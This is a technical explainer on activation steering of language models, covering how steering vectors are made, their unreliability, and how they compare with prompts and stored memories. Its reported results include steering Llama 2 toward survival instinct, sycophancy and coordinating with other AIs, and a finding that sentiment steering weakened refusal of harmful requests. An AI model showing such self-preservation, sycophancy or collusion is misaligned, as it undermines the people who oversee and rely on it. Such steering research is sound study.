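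ChatGPT also has presets for tone. Users can keep the default or choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, and then set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists separately. Each of these separate settings, which Komando (2026) calls "dials" in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, has only three positions. Saved memories can weaken a preset, for instance if the user once asked for serious replies and later chooses Quirky. For Claude, Anthropic listed four preset styles in May 2026: Normal, Concise, Formal and Explanatory.

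Users can't tell from a menu how the software carries out their choice. Choosing "More" warmth could add a sentence to the prompt, switch to a model trained to be warmer or add a steering vector. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the settings "likely work as an extension of the custom instructions feature", which would make them prompts. OpenAI's guide for developers calls its persona prompts "similar to" ChatGPT's presets, but this shows only that prompts can produce such personalities. Google and Anthropic are more explicit about memory, stating that their assistants retrieve text about the user and supply it to the model.

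## How a steering vector is made and applied

Where a prompt intervention adds text, activation steering adds a steering vector to the residual stream. The basic method for making and using one has four steps:

1. Collect contrastive pairs, each consisting of two texts that differ in the target property and as little else as possible. For informality, a pair could be an informal and a formal version of the same email.
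2. Run the frozen model on every text and record its activation at one layer and one token. Call the activation h⁺ for the informal version and h⁻ for the formal one.
3. Subtract within each pair and average the results: v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻).
4. When the model writes for a user, multiply v by the steering strength α and add it to the residual stream at the same layer: h′ = h + αv.

None of these steps trains the model, and using the vector requires only an addition per token. A short instruction also takes little compute. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) argues that the instruction's extra compute becomes negligible once a conversation runs to thousands of tokens, so low compute alone is a weak reason to prefer a vector.

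### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the model reads three pairs of emails.

| Email to | Informal, h⁺ | Formal, h⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |
| A bank | (3, 2) | (2, 4) | (1, −2) |
| A dentist | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

The steering vector v is (2, −1). Subtracting the average formal activation from the average informal one gives the same vector, which is why researchers also call the method difference in means. Shuffling the pairs would therefore not change v, but writing the texts in pairs is still useful because it keeps the topics of the two groups the same. If all the informal emails were to friends and all the formal ones to banks, v would also contain the difference between friends and banks.

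Suppose the model is about to write a greeting and its activation is (2, 3). To keep the example simple, let the first number be the logit of "Hi" and the second the logit of "Dear".

| α | h′ | Probability of "Hi" | Probability of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 4) | 2% | 98% |
| 0 | (2, 3) | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | (3, 2.5) | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | (4, 2) | 88% | 12% |

A negative α subtracts the vector and makes the greeting more formal, so one vector can serve people with opposite tastes. With α = 1, the vector moves the average formal activation to the average informal one. But if the activation is already informal, at (4, 2), the same α moves it to (6, 1), which is further than any of the example emails. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of the method. The same amount is added however much of the property is already present, so α doesn't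 fully determine the result. In a real model, more layers process h′ before it becomes logits, and the probabilities may change less smoothly than they do here.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced a version called Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations as it continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model wrote an insult without steering, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

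A vector made from a single pair also captures any other differences between its two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair shared a multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that showed its opposite. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. They then steered the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat on 50 new questions per behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

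| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Steering moved six behaviours in the intended direction, both when raising and when lowering them. Sycophancy fell slightly when the vector was supposed to raise it, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that steering worked consistently for all seven. The sycophancy vector worked better in free text on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Given a question about eating only dessert, that model generated a reply calling it a great idea with α = 2 and one advising against it with α = −2.

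### Which texts to contrast

Pairs that differ only in an answer letter isolate the behaviour well, but if "A" always labelled the answer that shows the behaviour, v would partly represent the letter A. Researchers therefore randomise which letter goes with which answer.

Researchers can also create the contrast with instructions or examples that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues compared seven types of prompt on 36 datasets in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). All seven had a positive effect on average, and none clearly beat the others.

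The number of pairs also matters. In a related master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed vectors from random subsets of a set of 500 pairs and compared each with the vector from all 500. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. On most datasets, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly high because each subset was part of the set he compared it with. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from only 5 to 30 pairs varied too much for them to tell the prompt types apart. Someone with 20 suitable emails might therefore get a rather different vector from a different 20.

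The texts also determine whether the vector is personal. A contrast that uses Ruth's own emails can personalise the model, whereas one that uses only strangers' emails just customises it.

### Which layer and which tokens

Researchers usually choose a layer by steering at each one in turn and keeping the one with the largest effect on held-out questions. Panickssery and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best in the smaller Llama 2 model. Activations for refusing and complying answers first separated clearly at layer 10. When the researchers added the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the relevant information.

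The best layer varies with the model and the property. For a vector about weddings in GPT-2-XL, an older model, Turner and colleagues got the best results at layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The way layers are compared can also affect which one appears best. Panickssery and colleagues used the same α at every layer and acknowledge that another layer might have worked better with a different α.

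Researchers choose one token position for reading activations and one or more for adding the vector. They often read at the last token, as in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), because the activations there can depend on all the earlier text. Panickssery and colleagues read at the answer letter, which is the token where the two prompts differ.

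Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it affects the reply but not how the model processes the prompt. Adding it to the prompt's tokens too would change their keys and values in later layers, and therefore the information the reply can draw from them. They suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow a stronger effect before the text deteriorates.

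### How long the vector is

The length of v depends on the texts and the layer, so α = 1 can make a small change to the activations with one vector and a very large one with another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, avoids this by scaling most of its vectors to length 1. Panickssery and colleagues standardised lengths across behaviours but not across layers. Values of α from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

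Relative strength, η, is easier to compare:

η = |α| × (length of v) ÷ (typical length of h)

In the example, v = (2, −1) has a length of 2.24. If a typical activation has the same length as (2, 3), which is 3.61, then α = 1 gives η = 2.24 / 3.61 = 0.62. Scaling v to length 1 gives (0.89, −0.45), and the operator would then need α = 2.24 to get the same η.

### When the vector applies

An ungated vector affects every request. This is a problem for Ruth, who wants terse emails but also wants a faithful translation of her aunt's letter. A gate solves it by deciding for each request x whether to add the vector:

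h′ = h + α · g(x) · v, where g(x) is 1 or 0

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) builds such a gate from a second vector that represents the condition. The software compares the request's activations with this vector and steers only if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The paper introduced the gate so that a model would refuse only some kinds of request, because an ungated refusal vector made it refuse everything. The gate is highly sensitive to its settings, including the threshold, so bad tuning could put Ruth's terseness into the translation or leave it out of her emails.

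### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Contrastive pairs require someone to decide in advance which property to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a large catalogue of directions without labelled examples. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers want sparse autoencoders because models represent more properties than their activations have numbers, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

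A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and feature j has two vectors, an encoder eⱼ and a decoder dⱼ:

aⱼ = σ(h · eⱼ + bⱼ)  
h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + a constant

Here bⱼ is a learned number and σ sets low values to zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property. Another language model labels a feature by examining the texts that activate it. Adding αdⱼ to the residual stream steers the model toward the feature. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment with Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers instead held a feature at a fixed value, which is called clamping. Unlike with addition, the size of the change then depends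 on how active the feature already is.

The catalogue may have no feature for the wanted property, or may split it among several. Soo and colleagues therefore combined the autoencoder with contrastive examples. They subtracted average feature values instead of raw activations, so they could see which features made up the difference. They then removed features that were active too often to be specific and features that responded mainly to the marker at the start of a text. From the rest, they kept the strongest and computed a steering vector to produce them.

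They tested the method on nine goals, such as anger, praise and writing about London. They scored the results by multiplying a judge model's ratings for behaviour and coherence, each from 0 to 1. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the combined method averaged 0.47, against 0.22 for the ordinary mean difference and 0.14 for a single feature. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.40, 0.27 and 0.23, though the mean difference scored highest on three of the nine goals. The completions were only 33 tokens long, so the scores don't show whether the effect would last through a full letter.

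### A trained vector

A difference in means describes how the model's average activations differ between two groups of texts, but it is calculated without testing whether adding it produces the desired text. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which trains a vector w to produce that text and leaves the model's weights frozen. "Rank-1" means that every change to an activation lies along a single direction.

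During training, w has two jobs. It detects a concept in each token's activation hᵢ and also pushes the activation toward the concept:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)  
hᵢ′ = hᵢ + (average of the k highest a in the text) × w

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts w to make example responses that contain the concept more probable, with a penalty that shrinks the detection scores outside the top k. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. After training, the operator steers by adding αw as usual. On AxBench, ReFT-r1 steered better than difference in means or autoencoder features, but not as well as a prompt.

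### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering by addition relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent properties as directions in activation space. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which this is approximately true of some properties, from a strong version, in which it is true of all or nearly all. For a steering vector to work well, its direction should also represent the same property across contexts, and moving further along it should increase that property without changing others.

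The idea that a direction can represent a concept is older than today's language models. In early systems that gave each word one fixed vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came close to "queen". Researchers have since trained simple classifiers to find directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal in language models, and have changed these behaviours by moving activations along those directions.

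There is also plenty of evidence against the strong version. The same word arithmetic turned "programmer" into "homemaker", because the direction for gender overlapped with those for occupations. Steering a language model toward positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. In some small networks, different distances along one direction represented different categories instead of different amounts. Some properties also lie along curves instead of straight lines. Braun concludes that the strong version is "almost certainly false", while the weak version has abundant support.

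In the comparison of seven prompt types, the vectors steered about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If a behaviour had a single direction and each type of prompt isolated it, the similarities would all be close to 1. Either several directions can produce the same behaviour or the vectors contain a lot that is unrelated to it.

Braun also found directions that completely separated the positive and negative activations, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This gives the hypothesis little support, because he fitted each direction to the same 1,000 activations that it separated. With 4,096 numbers per activation, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

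### When steering has the opposite effect

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets and two models. For each question, they calculated the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the opposite answer at seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions.

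Tan and colleagues traced part of this to the answer format. Even though they had balanced the training data, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", or better for one answer letter than the other. This bias can reverse a vector's effect on some questions. For example, if a vector adds 1 to the gap in favour of the behaviour and 2 in favour of "Yes", the gap rises by 3 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and falls by 1 when "No" does. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, the gap rises by 1 on average, even though steering lowers it on half of them.

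Braun and colleagues confirmed the problem on 36 datasets with the smaller Llama 2 model. Steering moved the gap the wrong way for about a third of questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent by dataset. A small move in the wrong direction won't always change the model's answer. The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice questions. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, compared the probabilities of good and bad written responses. On the same Llama 2 model, an ordinary steering vector had a positive slope for 64 per cent of prompts when targeting truthfulness and 48 per cent when targeting safety.

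Changing the prompt can also weaken a vector's effect. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with one prompt and used them with others that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Most vectors that worked with the original prompt still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people mostly want steering for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

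### What predicts reliability

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and each pair's difference. In the email example, the three similarities are 0.99, 0.80 and 0.89, so the agreement is 0.89. Differences of (2, 5), (2, −7) and (2, −1) would give the same v, but their agreement would be only 0.53, and the first would point slightly away from v.

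The other is how well v separates the two groups of activations. To measure it, they projected every activation onto the line along v and computed

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| ÷ √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

The informal emails in the example score 9, 4 and 5 along v, and the formal ones score 2, 0 and 1, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. A d′ near zero would mean that the two groups largely overlapped.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. An operator can calculate both before applying the vector, since they require only the activations used to make it. They predict which behaviours will be unreliable to steer, but not which individual requests will go wrong.

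### Choosing a layer for each request

The variation may be partly because different requests need steering at different layers. Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 and 6.5 layers from it in a Qwen model. Using each question's own best layer would have raised average steerability by 55 per cent in Llama 2 and 86 per cent in the Qwen model. Some gain was inevitable, because they picked the highest of 32 or 40 results for each question after seeing them all.

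For a fairer test, they trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question's text. On new questions, the share with a positive slope rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama 2 and from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to three layers at once, using yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. To find the largest possible gain, they tried every combination of three layers with the correct answers known. Without the answers, their predictor achieved 93 per cent of this gain on a Llama 3 model and 66 per cent on Aya.

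A simpler method, which predicted whether "Yes" or "No" would fit the trait and then used a fixed set of layers for that answer, did about as well. When both methods could also adjust the number of layers, it matched or beat the individual predictions in 19 of 24 comparisons. Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that much of the practical benefit comes from predicting the answer. Ruth's email to her landlord has no "Yes" or "No" to predict, so these results are weak evidence that choosing layers for each request would improve the email.

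## Whether prompts and steering vectors do the same thing

Prompts and steering vectors both change a model's output by changing its activations, so one might be able to replace the other. An operator could then swap the thousand tokens of Ruth's profile for a single vector of 4,096 numbers. The argument for this has four steps:

1. In a frozen model, a prompt can affect the reply only by changing the activations of the tokens after it.
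2. Its effect on a token at any layer is therefore a difference, Δ, which is the activation with the prompt minus the activation without it.
3. Adding Δ to the activation without the prompt gives the activation with it.
4. Steering consists of adding vectors to activations, so a steering vector can replace the prompt.

The first three steps follow from how the model works, and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses them to describe any prompt as a form of steering. The fourth step doesn't follow, because there is a separate Δ for every token, layer and request, whereas operators usually add the same steering vector everywhere. Δ would match such a vector only if it kept the same direction and length from token to token. For a stored vector to replace Ruth's profile, Δ would also have to stay the same whatever she asked.

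Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove an exact match in a much narrower case, a single attention computation in which one query reads a fixed set of earlier tokens. In this case, adding some vector to the last token of the request gives the same output as adding an extra prompt token. The proof requires that some change to the steered token can alter how well its key matches the query without altering its value.

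The vector changes the last token of the request so that it has the same effect on attention as that token and a prompt token together. Suppose the last token has an attention weight of 1 and a value of 0, and the prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of 4. Together they have a weight of 4 and an average value of 3, so the vector must give the steered token that weight and value. But a later query might weight the two tokens equally, which would make their average value 2, while the steered token would still supply 3. Zhu and Zhu show that the match holds for queries that keep the tokens' relative weights the same, and that the error for other queries grows at most in proportion to their distance from these. In OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts tended to produce larger errors, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace a whole profile with a vector. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the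 equivalence extends to a full model.

### The Bayesian account

A prompt and a vector could have the same effect on behaviour even if they produced different activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as if it reflected a degree of belief in a concept, such as "the speaker is a narcissist". The odds of a concept are the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, evidence adds to the logarithm of the odds. In this account, examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the starting point:

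log-odds = b + γNᵖ + aα

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, N is the number of examples and γ is the weight of their evidence. The power p is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The steering strength is α, and a measures how strongly the vector acts. Bigelow and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which the log-odds rise steadily along the vector's direction, so equal increases in α add equal amounts to the log-odds.

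Suppose the concept is "write tersely" and the examples are Ruth's emails. Let b = −4, γ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and a = 2. With 16 emails and no steering, the log-odds are −4 + 0.5 × 4 = −2, so the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12 per cent.

| Emails in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 144 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

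Each column follows an S-shaped curve that is flatter near 0 and 100 per cent and steeper in between. Raising α from 0 to 1 adds 10 percentage points with no emails but 38 with 16 emails. It also reduces the number of emails needed to reach 50 per cent from 64 to 16, so on this account a vector can substitute for examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including narcissism and psychopathy. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, steered it at various strengths, and asked whether it would say a given statement. They fitted the four constants for each persona, then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the predictions and the model's actual answers.

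The fit is impressive, but it is to averages over many questions. If steering added a constant to the log-odds, it would shift the answer to every question in the same direction, but Tan and colleagues found that on some datasets it shifted almost half of them the wrong way. Bigelow and colleagues also tested mostly yes-or-no concepts. Steering had no clear effect on one model, Phi-4-mini, and the pattern broke down at very large steering strengths. Even if the equation fit perfectly, it would show that prompts and vectors are interchangeable for only one concept at a time, whereas Ruth's profile contains several facts that matter for different requests.

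### Different strengths at different tokens

Heyman and Vandeputte measured Δ by prompting Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic and comparing its activations on the same responses with and without the prompt. Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and they saw the same unevenness with other traits and models. An ordinary steering vector adds the same shift at every token, so it reproduces the effect of a prompt poorly.

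They designed a better copy, called a Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which calculates a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = ReLU(h · w + c)

The vector v is the direction of the change, w detects where the prompt would have had an effect, and c is a learned number. To train a PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte prompted a model to show a trait and kept the coherent responses that showed it. They then adjusted v, w and c to make the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version steers a single layer and another steers every layer.

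The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers adjusted each steering method's strength so that its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
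| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token clearly helps when steering a single layer. When every layer is steered, constant vectors work about as well, so the variation can't be essential to the result. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model's later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the tokens where it is needed.

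For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the every-layer PSR produced activations that were closer to the prompt's from layer 10 onwards than those produced by a different prompt for the same trait. This is good evidence that steering can reproduce a prompt for a single trait. Steering worked less well for formatting instructions, which Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 per cent of the time when prompted and 71.9 per cent with the best steering method. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a vector for "use sections" doesn't contain. On the instructions without such details, an every-layer PSR beat prompting on three of four models.

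A PSR learns from prompts that already work, so someone still has to write them. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method targets single instructions and is not yet a drop-in replacement for prompting.

Prompts and vectors also usually differ in timing, since a prompt comes before the reply and most operators add a steering vector at every token of the reply. Zhu and Zhu tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. On four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering. It could even influence the format of a final answer after long reasoning. Their experiments don't show whether the altered activations carry the effect forward or whether the first few words of the reply do. A reply that begins with "Sorry", for example, is likely to continue as a refusal.

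### Prompted and unprompted values

A model can express a value because it is prompted to or because its training inclined it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the two for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected a model's responses to thousands of real user queries, with and without a prompt to prioritise the value. Within each set, they took the difference in mean activations between responses that expressed the value and responses that didn't. This gave a prompted vector and an intrinsic vector for each value.

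The two vectors partly overlapped, so Han and colleagues removed from each its component along the other and steered Qwen2.5-7B with the remainders. The table shows the average increase in how strongly the model endorsed a value, across ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |
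| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompting adds more of its own effect than steering does, because the prompted vector kept most of its effect. It did so on the questionnaire, but in free-form answers both vectors lost about half of their effect.

The leftover parts also produced different writing. When the researchers steered toward achievement, frequent words included "achieve" and "excellence" with the prompted part, but "provide" and "consider" with the intrinsic part. Across all values, the proportion of distinct word pairs was about twice as high with the intrinsic part. A vector made from prompted responses might therefore lead the model to tell Ruth about security when she only wanted secure investments.

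Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gave similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Han and colleagues interpret the common direction as a general tendency to follow instructions. Adding this direction made a model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but hardly helped with strict data formats. A prompt about a value therefore seems to have at least two effects, strengthening the value and making the model more compliant.

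Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, emphasise the similarities. They adapted literary translations to one translator's style, using either prompts or sparse autoencoder features chosen by contrast. Both methods had similar effects on the layers that encode the style, "suggesting a similar mechanism at play". This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, since the mechanisms of two interventions can overlap only partly.

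### Storing what a user said as a vector

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, directly tested whether a vector can replace a profile. He stored a user's statement as a vector, removed the text and checked what two frozen models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, could still do from the vector alone.

Suppose Ruth says "I can't stand jazz music" on Monday. Jumle's software runs the model twice on an ordinary follow-up, such as a request for new music, once after her statement and once with a reference text or nothing in place of the statement. It subtracts the second set of activations from the first, averages the difference over the follow-up's tokens and stores the result, called a shift, with a key that represents the topic. If a request on Friday matches the key closely enough, the software adds the shift to the activations at three late layers.

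Jumle predicted that such a memory would lose most of what a prompt provides. When the statement is in the context, attention recomputes its effect for every question. A stored shift is a fixed average of that effect, so it should keep only the part that is the same for every question.

The 41 test items were 15 leanings (such as being vegetarian or on a tight budget), 8 dislikes, 6 preferences for one thing among many (such as a favourite genre) and 12 facts (such as a dog's name). Jumle preregistered the study by fixing the claims and the rules for judging them before running it. Qwen3.5-9B was the original judge model. For leanings and dislikes, a coherent reply scored 1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against her and 0 if they did neither. Incoherent replies also scored 0.

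| Result | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated replies left unchanged (α = 2) | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Facts used cleanly, best strength | 15% | 12% |
| Facts used cleanly, statement in context | 96% | 98% |
| Leanings: change in score (α = 1) | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Leanings: statement in context | +0.72 | +0.81 |
| Dislikes: opposite statement subtracted | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Dislikes: similar statements subtracted | −0.38 | −0.37 |
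| Dislikes: nothing subtracted | −0.25 | −0.31 |

#### Facts

Stronger steering made the models mention facts more often, but without using them properly. At α = 2, nearly nine in ten replies contained the fact but didn't use it cleanly, and most of these were loops. When asked for the dog's name, a model typically answered "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The memory also never improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?". The models were right 94 per cent of the time with the statement in context, but without it they always answered "No", which is right half the time.

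A follow-up experiment on two small models helps explain the failure. Jumle ran prompts that differed only in the dog's name and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at the position of the name switched the answer completely, but copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The models apparently retrieved the name from where the user had stated it, and adding a vector elsewhere doesn't give them a stated name to retrieve.

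#### Leanings and the failed claim

Leanings survived better because a vegetarian's preference affects answers to any question about food in roughly the same way. Only a narrow range of steering strengths was useful, though. At α = 2, the judge rated 61 per cent of the smaller model's replies incoherent, and 41 per cent of the larger model's. The effect was strong for vegetarians and early risers but absent for people with coeliac disease or lactose intolerance, for whom a bad recommendation is more harmful.

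Jumle's preregistered claim about leanings required a gain at both α = 1 and α = 2 and a clear difference from every control, such as a random vector of the same length. The claim failed on both models. At α = 2, the intervals for the gain included zero, as did the interval for the difference between the memory and the random vector.

Whether the claim fails depends on the judge. Jumle had other models relabel all 34,200 replies. The original judge was stricter than the other competent judges, rating 62 per cent of preference replies coherent where they rated 72 to 76 per cent coherent. Under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, the gains at α = 2 were 0.36 and 0.28, with intervals above zero, and the claim passed on both models.

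That result is weaker than it seems, because the claim failed under each of the three judges separately. A vote can cancel some of the judges' individual errors, but one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was so unreliable that Jumle excluded it from the conclusions. Of the replies that it labelled as using a fact, 48 per cent didn't contain the fact. Jumle also added the panel after the planned analysis and never carried out the planned human check. The evidence suggests that leanings transfer to some extent, but nobody has measured well how much.

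#### Dislikes recalled as likes

When the software subtracted nothing, or subtracted the average of similar statements such as "I can't stand rock music", the memory made the models recommend what the user disliked. After "I can't stand jazz music", the larger model suggested Miles Davis and Bill Evans.

An example with two invented numbers shows how this can happen. The first number represents the topic of jazz, and the second represents the user's attitude.

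| Text | Activation | "I can't stand jazz" minus this text |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't stand jazz" | (5, −1) | |
| "I'm a huge jazz fan" | (5, 1) | (0, −2) |
| "I can't stand rock" | (0, −1) | (5, 0) |
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (5, −1) |

For a dislike of jazz, subtracting the opposite statement removes the topic from the steering vector and leaves the dislike. The other two choices leave mostly the topic, and a model steered toward jazz tends to recommend it. The attitude is the smaller part of these vectors because models represent negation weakly. For positive leanings, topic and attitude point the same way, so all three choices steered the model in the right direction.

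This result held under the original judge and two of the other competent judges. The remaining competent judge's scores pointed in the same direction, but the interval for subtracting nothing touched zero. The evidence comes from only seven or eight dislikes and two related models, and Jumle wrote the opposite statements by hand. Jumle calls the fixed-average explanation an interpretation, not a proof. Still, anyone who stores a preference as a vector should check its sign before using it.

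### Which gives better control

Even if prompts and vectors work differently, an operator may only want to know which works better. AxBench compares them on 500 concepts, using ordinary instructions such as a request to write a poem. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

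score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three gives 0 overall, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the request. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. For the prompt, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept. The table gives scores averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

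| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations along several directions) | 0.741 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting scored only slightly higher than ReFT-r1 in the 2-billion-parameter model (0.698 to 0.633 at one layer), but the gap was large in the 9-billion-parameter model, which was much better at following the prompt.

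Two papers defend sparse autoencoders. In the first, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that Wu and colleagues used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect words in the input, while others mainly affect the output, and few do both. To find features that affect the output, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely its associated words became. Keeping only high-scoring features raised the result on the larger Gemma model to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another.

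Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. But Arad and colleagues' features already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. The filter also removes the concepts whose features it rejects, so the new scores cover fewer concepts than the old ones. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

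Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the features' labels instead. They relabelled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and chose a strength for each. In several forums, the features then scored about as well as the LoRA adapter. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher. They call prompting a hard baseline to match because developers train models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point about what autoencoders reveal, but it doesn't help an operator choose a method.

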